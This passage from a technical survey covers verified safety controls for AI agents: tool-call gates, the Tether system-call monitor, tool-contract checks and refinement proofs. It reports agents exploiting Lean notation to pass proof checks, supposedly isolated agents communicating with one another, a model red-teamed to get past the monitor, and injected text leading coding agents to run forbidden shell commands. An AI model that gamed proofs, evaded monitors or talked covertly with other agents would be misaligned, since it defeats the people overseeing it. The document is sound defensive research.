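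Isolation also makes the other conditions much easier to establish. Engineers can study each tool without an agent present and show that its model covers its effects and that its records stay accurate. Because isolation prevents agents from adding to those effects, the findings hold for every agent, and engineers do not have to repeat the work for each new one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent can keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there. The condition also concerns only what the agent can change, so it does not prevent secrets from leaking between virtual machines on the same hardware. A designer may also be wrong to assume that agents are isolated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had been communicating with one another.

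### Between the check and the action

Time passes between a check and the action it permits. A program may check that a path leads to a file in the workspace, then open the path a moment later. If another program has changed a directory or link in the meantime, the same path may now lead to a different file. The check was correct when it ran, but it was wrong to assume that nothing relevant would change before the program used the result.

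A program can often avoid this gap by opening the file before checking it, so that it checks and uses the same file. Payments and messages can't be opened first in this way, so the Airlock requires a proof that tolerates delay. While the agent works on its next request, the Airlock runs its control routine repeatedly and publishes a numbered view of the records after each step. A request names the view it relies on and a number n, and its proof must cover every state that could result from up to n further control steps. If more than n steps pass, the request expires.

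Suppose the ledger stands at 1,400 euros and the agent prepares two requests for 500 each, both based on the view showing that total. Each proof is correct by itself, since 1,400 + 500 = 1,900, but both payments together would bring the total to 2,400. The Airlock runs the first request and refuses the second, because another call has run since that view appeared. An accepted proof is also valid for only one call, so the agent cannot reuse it to repeat a payment.

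The proof must also concern the call that actually runs. Even a sound checker would not help if the input could be swapped after the check, or if the wrong statement were proved. The Airlock builds the statement itself because an agent could redefine notation so that its text looks like the right statement but means something trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited this kind of weakness in a system for submitting Lean proofs.

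The world also changes while no tool is running, and the control routine has to allow for that. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost 2 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop, so the contract must require a reserve of 10 euros at all times. The control routine checks the bill every 5 minutes. At 80 euros it can wait, because the bill will be at most 90 by the next check, which leaves enough to stop the jobs. At 81 euros it has to stop them at once, because the bill could reach 91 by the next check, leaving 9 euros for a shutdown that can cost 10.

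### Two path checks that failed

One of the Model Context Protocol's reference servers gives agents access to files. It is supposed to restrict them to directories that the user has allowed, which is essentially rule 1. Two flaws in the enforcement of this rule became public in July 2025.

In the first flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server treated a path as inside an allowed directory if the path began with the directory's name, so `/work-old` would count as part of `/work`. The second, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), involved symbolic links, through which a path inside an allowed directory could lead to a file outside it. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported both flaws, and version 2025.7.1 of the server fixes them.

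A proof at the tool interface could have caught only the first of these two similar flaws. Paths and directory names are both text, so a containment query like Watson's could expose the difference between the code's test and a correct definition of "inside". But if someone had copied the code's test into the specification instead, the proof would have succeeded even though the specification was inadequate.

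The second flaw can't be detected from the text of a call. A model of the interface that treats a path as a string will record a read of a file in the workspace even when the kernel has opened a file somewhere else. This is a failure of fidelity, and repairing it requires consulting the file system. The result can go out of date before the server opens the file, so the repair must also handle the gap between check and use.

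### Watching what a command does

Coverage is hardest to establish for a shell. Because a shell can run any command, an accurate model of it would have to allow almost any effect, and almost no call could then be proved safe. *Tether*, a monitor from Google DeepMind, instead runs each command and then works out what the command did before anything becomes permanent.

The command runs in a disposable copy of the file system. It can read the real files, but its changes go into a separate layer. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel, and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy. Outgoing network requests wait in a local proxy until the monitor has checked everything up to that point. If the policy allows every action, Tether merges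 the changes into the real file system. Otherwise it discards them. Tether keeps the results of the run it recorded instead of running the command again, so the files that reach the real system are the ones the monitor checked.

The monitor also gives every file a label, from Public up to Secret, and labels travel with the data. The running example in *Tether* has a company inventory labelled Sensitive and a harmless status report labelled Public. The agent issues three commands:

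| Command | Inferred action | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Upload from the report to an outside site | Public | Allowed |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | Changes to Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3. Upload the report | Upload from the report to an outside site | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical. A policy that checks each command by itself must treat them alike, so it either blocks the harmless upload or allows the inventory to be uploaded. With labels, the single rule that only Public files may leave is enough. If the agent had copied the inventory through temporary files, each copy would have had the same label.

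This is more precise than the crude policy for rule 2, which refuses every `send` once the agent has read a secret file. After the second command, the agent can still upload a different public file, because the copy didn't put the inventory into the language model's context, the text that the model reads. If the agent had printed the inventory on the screen, Tether would have raised the label of the whole context, and the full policy would refuse any later upload because it might contain inventory data.

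System calls do not show exactly which bytes went where. If a script reads file a and later writes file b, Tether infers a flow from a to b, even if the script wrote only the date. This is the right way to err, because coverage requires the inferred actions to include every real flow. They may also include flows that never happened, which causes some false alarms.

The benchmark policy in *Tether* has 24 rules, and Lean proofs show that it maintains seven properties over action sequences of any length, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. The proofs apply to abstract actions and don't cover the translation that produces them. If the translation misses a copy, the target file will have the wrong label, and the monitor will allow an upload it should have refused, even though every theorem still holds. The translation is therefore part of the trusted base, along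 with the kernel, the tracing software, the copying layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

### How good is the translation?

Nobody has proved the translation correct, so the evidence for it comes from testing. The main test is a form of fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs. A generator creates a random plan of operations on files with known labels and derives the sequence of abstract actions that Tether ought to infer. It also turns the plan into a real script, randomly choosing for each step one of the many ways Linux can move data, such as an ordinary utility, a chain of programs, or a direct transfer inside the kernel. Tether runs the script, and the monitor evaluates both the expected and the inferred actions. If the two decisions or the final labels differ, the translation has a bug. This method is good at finding mistakes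 in how the translation handles known mechanisms, but it cannot reveal a mechanism that the generator does not contain.

In a second test, the developers instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor on ten tasks, with up to fifteen rounds for each. Early versions had gaps, for instance in how they treated hard links, which are second names for the same file. Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero. The same model, in a second role, screened the attacker's commands and discarded any it judged to be outside Tether's claimed coverage, so the result applies only within that coverage.

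For an overall evaluation, *Tether* replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest consists of system-administration tasks in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena of software engineering in ten imitation production environments. In some runs the agent only does its job, and in others it also pursues a harmful side task. The comparison is with Auto Mode, the monitor in Claude Code, which has a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) judge each command:

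| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False positives | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, where the command line alone does not show what the script will do. But on LinuxArena, the language model given the policy raised fewer false alarms than Tether did.

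Tether raised 74 false alarms. In 50 of them the agent edited a protected file that its task had not mentioned, and in 7 it contacted a host that the task had not declared. Those refusals are arguably defensible. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened every file in a directory tree, including secret ones, after which Tether had to treat the agent as having read them. A monitor that observes only system calls probably could not avoid this.

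The perfect record applies to runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had a translation. The evaluation left out runs that depended on services it could not imitate and runs it could not replay to the end. Beyond these, *Tether* reports that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena call for a judgement about content. One example is malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit, because the policy permits that flow of data. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether cannot yet follow what happens inside these, but it can detect them and refuse them under a stricter policy. An honest task that needs a database would then have to wait for a person's approval.

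The false-positive rates might also be higher on new tasks, because the developers refined the policy over several rounds by trying it on benchmark runs. The prototype decrypts secure connections only to the services it imitates, so a real deployment would need a proxy that can decrypt other secure web traffic.

Tether still cannot cover Rule 2 in its full form because it observes only one run. Labels catch data that moves from file to file, but they do not reliably catch cases where a secret causes something not to happen, because a single trace records no event in those cases.

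### False descriptions

For most tools, a gate has only the tool's description to go by. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) examines a gate that hides dangerous tools from the agent unless the task needs them and the user has authorized them. The agent cannot call a hidden tool, even if an attacker's text has misled it, so the guarantee does not require trusting the model. But the gate relies on declarations that come with the tools to determine what each one does, what it needs and how risky it is, so those declarations must be trusted instead.

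In Iyer and Babu's simulated benchmark, a false risk label alone never got a dangerous tool past the gate, but false statements about a tool's effects did. The gate first selects tools whose declared effects serve the task and only then checks their risk, so a tool that appears irrelevant is rejected before its risk label is checked. At least for this gate, safety depends mainly on the accuracy of the declared effects.

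The proposed remedy, ContractGuard, verifies who signed a declaration, compares it with a trusted copy, and discards any undeclared effect at run time. With all three measures in place, no attack in the paper's model succeeded, even in a search of every possible falsification. Tests with six commercial and open models agreed with this result. The result depends on the trusted copy being accurate. A signature shows who vouches for a description, and the `write_file` tool could carry a valid signature from a developer who forgot to mention the metrics. Discarding undeclared effects is also easier in a simulation, where an effect is a variable that the program can delete. A message cannot be discarded once it has been sent, which is a reason to hold network requests until after the check, as Tether does.

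### Reading the tool's code

Adam and colleagues derive the description from the code rather than asking the developer for it. They use static analysis, which examines a program without running it and accounts for every possible execution. Their prototype works on tools written in Rust and looks for direct and indirect calls to the standard functions that write files or open network connections. For `write_file`, the resulting summary lists a file write that depends on the path and the content, and a network write that depends on the content. The summary now reveals the metrics message, so a policy that forbids network use for confidential projects will block the tool.

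Used alone, this method rejects too many tools. The path isn't known until the call, so the analysis has to assume that the tool might write anywhere. A policy that allows writes only in the workspace would then have to reject `write_file` altogether. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to replace each function that has an effect with a version that checks the effect first. The user's program sends limits with the call, such as "only under the workspace", and the replacement function checks the actual path against them. A second pass of the analysis confirms that every effect in the code has such a check and that nothing alters the limits before they reach it. Users still have to trust the library that contains the checks, but not that the developer used them properly.

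The prototype went through three scenarios, each in a version that the user intended and a version with an unwanted effect. A good mechanism should allow the first version and block the second. Adam and colleagues compared four set-ups:

| Protection | Correct decisions out of six | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Allowed all three unwanted effects |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 3 | Blocked a wanted file edit; allowed the metrics message and the upload of a secret key |
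| Static analysis alone | 5 | Blocked the wanted file edit |
| Static analysis with checks at each effect | 6 | None |

The comparison covers only six decisions, and the policy for each call came from an idealized source that always had the user's intention right. It still shows why the sandbox and the analysis are needed together. The sandbox applied one fixed rule to all situations, and the analysis could not distinguish a good path from a bad one.

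The analysis does not cover shell commands, databases or web services, which lie outside the tool's Rust code, so the prototype treats them cautiously or confines them at run time. It filters web access by domain name, which does not distinguish reading a post on a social network from publishing one. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where a sound analysis is considerably harder and would reject more legitimate calls. Tether can monitor a program in any language, but it observes only the current run, whereas static analysis covers runs that have not happened yet.

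A tool may also run on somebody else's server, where the user cannot see which program is installed. Adam and colleagues would use remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server certifies which program is running. This could confirm that the server runs the executable built from the analysed code. But the analysis covered only the Rust source, not the compiled machine instructions that the processor runs.

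## What a correct implementation preserves

An analysis of a tool's source code applies to the compiled program only if compilation preserves what the analysis established. A correct compiler gives some assurance of this because the program it produces refines the source, meaning that it does only what the source allows. In the same way, an agent framework's code refines a verified model of the framework if it implements the model correctly. Refinement preserves rule 1, under which the agent reads only files in the workspace, at every such step. Whether it also preserves a secrecy rule such as rule 2 depends on how the rule is formulated, and a correct implementation can leak a secret that its specification protects.

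### Fewer traces

Suppose for the moment that the model M and the implementation S describe events in the same terms, so that refinement means T(S) ⊆ T(M). If some run of S read `/home/ana/letters.txt`, that run would also be a run of M, but the proof shows that M has no such run. S may omit runs that M allows, but it cannot add one that the proof rules out.

The argument is not specific to rule 1. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, note that refinement never invalidates a rule about single traces. This covers every safety property and, if the traces are complete runs, rules that require something to happen, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Refinement does not guarantee a useful implementation, because if M lets the framework refuse any call, an implementation that refuses every call is a valid refinement.

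Rule 2, under which nothing the agent sends depends on a secret file, compares two runs. Take any two runs of S with the same public inputs. Both are also runs of M, and M obeys rule 2, so the agent sent the same messages in both. S therefore obeys rule 2 as well. Removing traces only removes pairs that could have violated the rule. In general, refinement preserves a hyperproperty H that is closed under taking subsets:

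if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider show that this class includes all safety hyperproperties, the rules whose violations a finite set of finite traces can always demonstrate.

In practice S has more detail than M, and a translation α connects them, so refinement preserves rule 2 only for the translated traces. Suppose a message in M is a set of fields, but the code must write them in some order. If one bit of a password determines the order, M's list of messages is the same for both values of the bit, but anyone who reads the network traffic can tell the two values apart. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes "devious" refinements of this kind, in which several concrete values represent one abstract value.

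To exclude them, α must not merge anything that the observer can distinguish. If sent(t) is again the list of messages in a run, and obs(t) is what the observer sees in a real run, we need:

if sent(α(t₁)) = sent(α(t₂)), then obs(t₁) = obs(t₂)

Runs with equal public inputs in S must also have equal public inputs in M. If both conditions hold, rule 2 for M implies that the observer of S learns nothing about the secret files. A model without a clock cannot meet the first condition if the observer can measure time, so constant-time code needs separate treatment.

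### The refinement paradox

The argument for rule 2 fails for weaker definitions of secrecy, such as possibilistic secrecy, which calls a system secure if the same outputs are possible whatever the secret is. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) gives a small example. A program holds a secret bit h and outputs a bit l. The specification allows l to be 0 or 1 whatever h is, but the implementation always sets l to h.

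| Secret h | Output l | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Removed |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Removed |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

Under the specification, someone who sees an output of 0 cannot infer the secret h, because either value of h could have produced it. The implementation has only two traces, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the specification contains both, so the refinement is valid. But the implementation's output always equals h, so it leaks the whole bit.

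Generalized noninterference, the weaker alternative to rule 2, fails here because the implementation has removed a run that the property requires. Given the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1), there must be a third with the output of the first and the secret of the second, which is (1, 0). Removing runs can break any rule that requires a further run to exist.

Such an implementation can be written by accident. Suppose a message format ends with unused bytes, and its specification allows them to have any value. The fastest implementation leaves whatever was already in that memory, which may be part of `keys.txt`, so it can send out passwords while conforming to the specification.

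*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob (1989) with showing that a consistent refinement can lose the security of its specification, and takes the name "refinement paradox" from Morgan (2009). The paradox can be explained in terms of sets of traces, since a subset need not share the properties of the whole set. This explanation builds on McLean, whom Clarkson and Schneider credit with first formalizing security policies as properties of such sets.

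*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement aims to preserve the properties that a specification describes, while secrecy here is a property of the specification itself. In refinement, "the output may be 0 or 1" means that the implementer can choose either output, but possibilistic secrecy needs it to mean that both outputs must remain possible.

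### Repairs

The simplest repair is to reject specifications that leave open a choice that an observer can see. Rule 2 already rejects the specification in the table before anyone implements it, because the traces (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same public inputs and different outputs. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) adopts a deterministic definition of noninterference after showing how the possibilistic one fails. The drawback is that designers must settle every visible detail in the specification, including the unused bytes.

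This repair has a gap for agents because Rule 2 compares only runs that share the language model's random draws. If an implementation takes its "random" bit from the secret and outputs it, two runs with different secrets have different draws, so the rule never compares them and the leak goes undetected. The trusted base must therefore include the assumption that the draws are independent of the secret files.

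Another repair is to use probabilities. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* replaces the free choice with a fair coin, and a refinement must then give each outcome at least the probability that the specification guarantees. The specification guarantees an output of 0 with probability one half, but the copying program never outputs 0 when the secret is 1, so it is no longer a refinement.

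One can also change the relation and accept an implementation only if it is "ignorance preserving", meaning it reveals no more about the secret than the specification does. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan develop orderings that compare information flow in programs with both random and nondeterministic choices in *A Kantorovich-Monadic Powerdomain for Information Hiding, with Probability and Nondeterminism*.

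Concurrency adds a difficulty, because other programs can see an operation while it is in progress. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kernel that passes messages between threads, which are programs running side by side. The specification checks the policy and delivers the message in one indivisible step. The implementation first adds one to a counter of attempts, then checks the policy, and subtracts one if the policy forbids the message. The counter is the same before and after a refused attempt, so comparing whole operations reveals no difference. But a thread on another processor core can read the counter between the two changes and learn of an attempt that the policy should have hidden.

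Their method requires each step of the implementation either to be silent, changing nothing that any thread can observe, or to correspond to a particular step of the specification by the same thread. The relation between the two sets of states must also preserve what each thread can distinguish. The early change to the counter is neither silent nor part of the specification, so the proof correctly fails. If every step passes, the specification's security conditions provably hold for the implementation too. The method also supports policies that deliberately release some information. In their second case study, a sealed-bid auction, bids stay secret until the auction closes, and then the system publishes only the result.

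Sun and colleagues applied the method to ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep the programs on a shared aircraft computer apart. The multicore version had two leaks already known from the single-core version. In one, a sender could tell whether the receiver's queue was full, so information flowed back from the receiver to the sender. In the other, the standard did not require a check that a program owned the communication port it used. Sun and colleagues added the missing check and had the system silently discard messages when a queue was full, which protected secrecy but made delivery less reliable. They then took four weeks to prove the revised design secure, with 848 lines of simulation proof for a 260-line implementation model.

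They wrote that model by hand from the standard's text, and it leaves out timing. It also excludes visible nondeterminism, as do the security proofs of the seL4 and CertiKOS kernels. Agent frameworks that run several tools at once need a step-by-step comparison of this kind, which Moon and Varshney's theorem does not provide.

### From the model to running code

All these results assume that refinement holds, so someone still has to establish it for the program that actually runs. There are several ways to do this.

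A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every program it accepts. Abate, Liotati and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation*, summarize the theorems behind CompCert, a compiler for C, and CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, as a single inclusion:

behaviours of the compiled program ⊆ behaviours of the source program

This is refinement again, with the strengths and weaknesses described above. It also describes what a whole program does, but not how a compiled component uses the machine. Abate and colleagues give the example of a component whose source specification requires it to add one to a variable x and leave other variables unchanged. The compiled version also overwrites two registers, which do not appear in the source. A programmer combining it with other machine code needs to know that. Abate and colleagues prove that a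 compiler for a small language carries such specifications down to the compiled code, even when it compiles modules separately. Linking with hostile code, which follows no specification, requires stronger theorems.

Even with a verified compiler, users must trust the mathematical definitions of the source and target languages, the program that checked the proof, and any unproved stage before or after the verified part. Testers have found bugs in these unproved stages. Many verified programs do not go through a verified compiler. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, lists what people trust when they run a program written in Lean: its compiler, its runtime in C and C++, the code generator LLVM, and any outside code linked in. Tether's monitor is written in Lean. For SampCert, a privacy library, Amazon uses a purpose-built code extractor instead of the Lean compiler, so the extractor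 must be trusted in the compiler's place.

Verifying a compiler also takes a lot of work. Amazon is building one called Waimea for its Trainium chips and has written about 200,000 lines of Lean so far. A full proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning is still a long-term goal, and the chip's instruction set changes several times a week.

When a compiler changes often, it can be easier to check each translation than to prove the compiler correct. After every compilation, a separate checker compares the output with the source and tries to prove that the output refines the source. The compiler can then contain mistakes, because the checker will reject a bad result. The guarantee instead depends on the checker and the definitions of the two languages being correct. The checker may also reject correct output if an optimization has rearranged the code in ways it cannot analyze, and a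 successful check covers only the program that was compiled.

With proof-carrying code, machine code arrives with a proof that it obeys a policy, and the recipient checks the proof, much as the Airlock does for a tool call. Barthe says this approach popularized machine-checked proofs about low-level programs. Because the proof is about the machine code, it does not have to assume that refinement preserved the policy. This avoids the paradox for a secrecy rule, although the proof still depends on what the model of the machine records.

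### Cedar

The third approach is to write the running program separately and test it against the verified model. Amazon does this for Cedar, the policy language that OpenShell is adopting. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. The authorizer allows a request if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. For the two-tool agent, one policy could permit reads in `/work` and another could forbid reads of `keys.txt`.

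*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1,673-line model in Lean, 5,714 lines of proofs about it, and 15,693 lines of production code in Rust. The proofs establish, among other things, that a request is denied whenever a "forbid" policy matches it, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and that every function terminates. They also cover slicing, an optimization that evaluates only the policies relevant to a request. If slicing left out a "forbid" policy, the authorizer could allow a request it should deny, but the proof shows that slicing never changes the decision. One version of slicing made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average in the experiments in *Cedar* (2024).

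In differential random testing, a generator produces policies, data and requests, and both versions evaluate them. Any disagreement means that at least one version is wrong. The developers also use property-based testing, which checks a stated property of the Rust code directly, for parts that have no Lean model or no finished proof. By 2024, the three methods had found 25 bugs:

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
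|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Lean model | 4 | The policy validator could run forever |
| Differential testing | 10 | Rust accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, and the model did not |
| Property-based testing | 11 | The formatter dropped some comments |

All four bugs found by proof were in the validator, which checks policies for type errors before use. Random testing missed the endless loop because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. Some disagreements between the model and the implementation exposed faults in the model, such as its rejection of the valid address "::". Another disagreement arose because the two measured text length in different units, and the developers dropped that feature. Differential testing thus also checks the specification, which a proof about the model takes as given.

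The totals do not show which method is better, because each method examined different parts of the system. The bugs that testing missed are more informative, and Disselkoen and colleagues list nine. Several were in interfaces that no test called, or appeared only with malformed input that the generator did not produce. Another was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, and the generator never produced an input that exposed it. An error in that operator can directly cause a wrong access decision.

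More tests help only if they exercise the right code. At one stage, 35.5% of the generated policy conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%. According to de Moura, by April 2026 Cedar was running about 100 million differential tests a night, and no version could ship unless the model, proofs and tests were up to date.

Suppose that n tests are independent random draws and that all pass. If a fraction p of the generator's inputs triggers a bug, the chance of missing it is:

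(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 100 million, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 100 million. That would be strong evidence about future requests from the same generator, but an agent searching for a way past the policy chooses its own requests and needs only one that fails. A proof of refinement would cover that request too.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to get such a proof. The first was to compile the Lean version to C and deploy that, but few programmers know Lean, the generated code is hard to debug, and a compiler bug could introduce memory errors. The second was to verify the Rust code directly, but they judged the available tools too limited. Those tools have since improved. De Moura describes Aeneas, which translates safe Rust into Lean so that programmers can prove facts about the code. Microsoft uses Aeneas for its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and a team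 at Google is building on it to verify Rust's riskier "unsafe" code.

Cedar's newer policy analyses still combine proof and testing. They answer questions such as whether one set of policies allows everything that another allows, as Watson's containment queries do. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five of these analyses sound and complete in Lean, assuming that the external solver is correct. The proofs exposed subtle errors in the translation from policies to formulas. The framework took more than 660 hours to build, but modelling and proving all five analyses with it then took one working day. Developers ported the analyses to Rust for production and test the port daily against the Lean version. A user who asks whether a new policy allows more than the old one therefore relies on the Lean proofs, the tests of the Rust port, and the assumption that the solver is correct.

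| Link to the running code | What it covers | What it leaves trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Every program the compiler accepts | Language definitions, proof checker, unproved stages |
| Checking each translation | One compiled program | Language definitions and the translation checker |
| Differential testing | The inputs tested | Agreement on all other inputs, and the compiler and runtime of the production code |

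### One policy for several coding agents

A permission policy may itself need translating, because companies often use several coding agents, each with its own format for permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents a system that starts from a single definition of the tools an agent may use and the paths it may write to. The system turns that definition into files for seven agents: Cursor, Claude Code, VS Code, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro.

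Madatha argues that the permissions survive this translation under three assumptions. The compiler adds and removes no tools or paths. It checks the definition before it writes any output. And each coding agent, on reading its file, recovers exactly the tools and paths in the original. If D is the definition and Dₖ is the file for coding agent k, then:

tools that k reads from Dₖ = tools listed in D

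Under these assumptions, any limit that the original list satisfies also holds for the list each coding agent reads. The reasoning is valid, but the first and third assumptions contain most of what a verified compiler's theorem would prove. Madatha calls the argument semi-formal and has not yet validated the third, although testing it for one coding agent should take about a day.

Even with all three assumptions, the result covers only what each coding agent reads, and Madatha explicitly does not assume that every agent enforces it. Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside the list. Cursor does not check the list in this way, but the system installs a hook that blocks certain dangerous shell commands. Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro enforce little or nothing at the level of the agent definition.

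For example, a definition for a code reviewer might allow reading and searching but not shell commands. All seven files can express this correctly. If text in a repository misleads the model into requesting a shell command, Claude Code blocks the call. In a coding agent that treats the list as advisory, the command runs unless a sandbox or some other control stops it. If it runs, the system has produced a trace that the definition forbids, so refinement has failed even though the translation was correct.

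An engineer could adapt Cedar's method to test all seven coding agents. Each agent would receive the same definition and attempt the same permitted and forbidden calls in a disposable environment. The engineer would then compare what happens with what the definition allows.

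## Full abstraction and protection against hostile lower-level code

A policy check usually shares a process with other code. The agent framework may load tools as libraries, those tools bring libraries of their own, and an attacker may control one of them. The correctness theorems for CompCert and CakeML describe whole programs, so they do not cover this case. A policy check is only one component of a program, and nothing forces the code linked with it to obey the source language's rules.

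Two examples show how a component that the compiler has translated correctly can still be open to attack from the code around it. *Robustly-Safe Compilation, or Efficient Secure Compilation* (Patrignani and Garg, 2018) describes a function that charges an account and asks for a PIN if the amount is above 10 euros. In the source language, other code can run this function only by calling it, so every charge goes through the amount check, but machine code may be able to jump past that check. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) considers a cryptographic library whose source code provably never reveals a server's private key. If a developer links the compiled library into a large C program, and an attacker takes over that program through a memory error, the attacker can read the key from memory.

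Some compiler theorems allow linking, but only with code that comes from the same source language or behaves as if it did. These theorems help programmers combine their own modules, but they don't cover a hostile library that behaves unlike any source program.

To state stronger guarantees, let p be a component, c source-level code linked with it, and c[p] the resulting whole program. The compiled component is p↓, and ℓ is lower-level code linked with it. The papers call c and ℓ contexts and treat them as the attacker. The guarantees in this section depend on the difference between what c can do to p and what ℓ can do to p↓.

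### Full abstraction

Abadi (1998), in *Protection in Programming-Language Translations*, proposed to judge a translation by what it lets linked code distinguish. Two components are equivalent if they produce the same observable results whatever code they run with:

p₁ ≈ p₂ means that T(c[p₁]) = T(c[p₂]) for every c

Equivalence of compiled components has the same definition, with ℓ in place of c. A compiler is fully abstract if it preserves equivalence in both directions:

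p₁ ≈ p₂ if and only if p₁↓ ≈ p₂↓

The step from left to right provides the security. Suppose two mail components are identical except that one contains the access key 1234 and the other contains 5678. If no source-level code can tell them apart, none can learn the key. A fully abstract compiler guarantees that no lower-level code can tell them apart either. The step from right to left rules out useless compilers, such as one that turns every component into the same program.

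Abadi applied this idea to a case of the refinement paradox. A specification says that a computer shows some fixed string in the corner of the screen, and the implementation shows the user's password there. The specification is the same whatever the password is, but an observer can distinguish implementations that show different passwords. Equivalent specifications therefore have distinguishable implementations, which full abstraction forbids.

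The same failure occurred in ordinary Java compilers. When a Java programmer marks a field of a class as private, code outside the class cannot read it, but a class nested inside that class can. In Abadi's example, class D has a private field x, a public method that sets x, and an inner class E that reads x.

Java compilers produce bytecode for the Java Virtual Machine, and in 1998 that bytecode had no inner classes. The compiler therefore moved an inner class E out of its enclosing class D. Because E still had to read D's private field x, the compiler added a method to D, `get_x`, that returns the value of x. Any other class in the same package could call `get_x` too. A few lines of bytecode could therefore distinguish a D object with x = 3 from one with x = 7, which no Java code outside D could do.

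How much this mattered depended on what else was in the package. Abadi notes that the Java system could reserve certain packages for trusted classes, and in those the extra method did no harm. The virtual machine also had a bytecode verifier, which rejected code that broke the type rules, for instance by reading another class's private field directly. The verifier limited the hostile code that ℓ could be, so more equivalences held. The linker, the loader, the operating system and the hardware can all contribute to this kind of protection, along with the compiler.

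Kennedy later found similar failures in the translation from C# to the intermediate language of Microsoft's .NET. According to Abate and colleagues, developers fixed some of the Java and .NET failures but left others because the security gain seemed too small to justify the repair.

Full abstraction also does not fix flaws in the source program. If a component broadcasts its own key, a fully abstract compiler will produce one that does the same.

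### Rules that hold whatever code is linked

Rule 1, under which the agent reads only files in the workspace, is about one component's behaviour, so a comparison of two components is a roundabout way to protect it. Abate and colleagues start from the rule instead. A component satisfies a rule R robustly if T(c[p]) ⊆ R for every c. A compiler robustly preserves trace properties if the following holds for every component p and every set of traces R:

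if T(c[p]) ⊆ R for every c, then T(ℓ[p↓]) ⊆ R for every ℓ

To prove this for a particular compiler, one would rather not reason about every possible rule. An equivalent condition does not mention rules at all:

if t ∈ T(ℓ[p↓]), then there is some c with t ∈ T(c[p])

So every trace that an attacker can cause at the lower level must also be one that some source-level attacker can cause. The two conditions are equivalent. Suppose the second holds and p satisfies R robustly. Any trace t of ℓ[p↓] is also a trace of some c[p], so t is in R. Conversely, suppose the first holds, and let R be the set of all traces that p can produce with any source-level code. Then p satisfies R robustly by definition, so p↓ must too. Each trace of p↓ is therefore one that p can produce with some source-level code.

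Suppose a component keeps the workspace path, `/work`, in a private variable, `root`, and opens a file only if it lies under `root`. No source-level code can change `root`, so the component never opens a file outside `/work`. If linked code can overwrite `root` after compilation, it can make the component open `/home/ana/letters.txt`, which no source-level code could make it do. The condition fails for that trace. To restore the condition, the system has to keep linked code from writing to the component's memory.

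A safety violation always shows up at some finite point in a trace, so for safety properties, and for rule 1, it is enough to reproduce the finite beginning of each trace. Abate and colleagues prove that this is strictly weaker than reproducing whole traces, using a source language that stops every program after a set number of events and a compiler that removes the limit. Source-level code with a high enough limit can reproduce any finite beginning of a compiled run, but none can reproduce a run that goes on for ever.

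Linked code can produce events of its own, and a hostile library that opens `letters.txt` itself breaks rule 1 without touching the component. Abate and colleagues describe two remedies. The language can forbid linked code to produce such events, in which case the compiled system must sandbox that code. Or each event in the trace can record who caused it, and the rule then applies only to the component's own events. The second remedy guarantees only that nobody can trick the component into a forbidden read. An agent needs the first, because rule 1 covers everything the agent reads. This again requires complete mediation, here of the libraries inside the process.

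### Why secrecy costs more than integrity

A compiler can robustly preserve every trace property and still fail to preserve noninterference. Abate and colleagues prove this with a toy compiler from a language that hides private variables from linked code to one that lets linked code read them but not change them.

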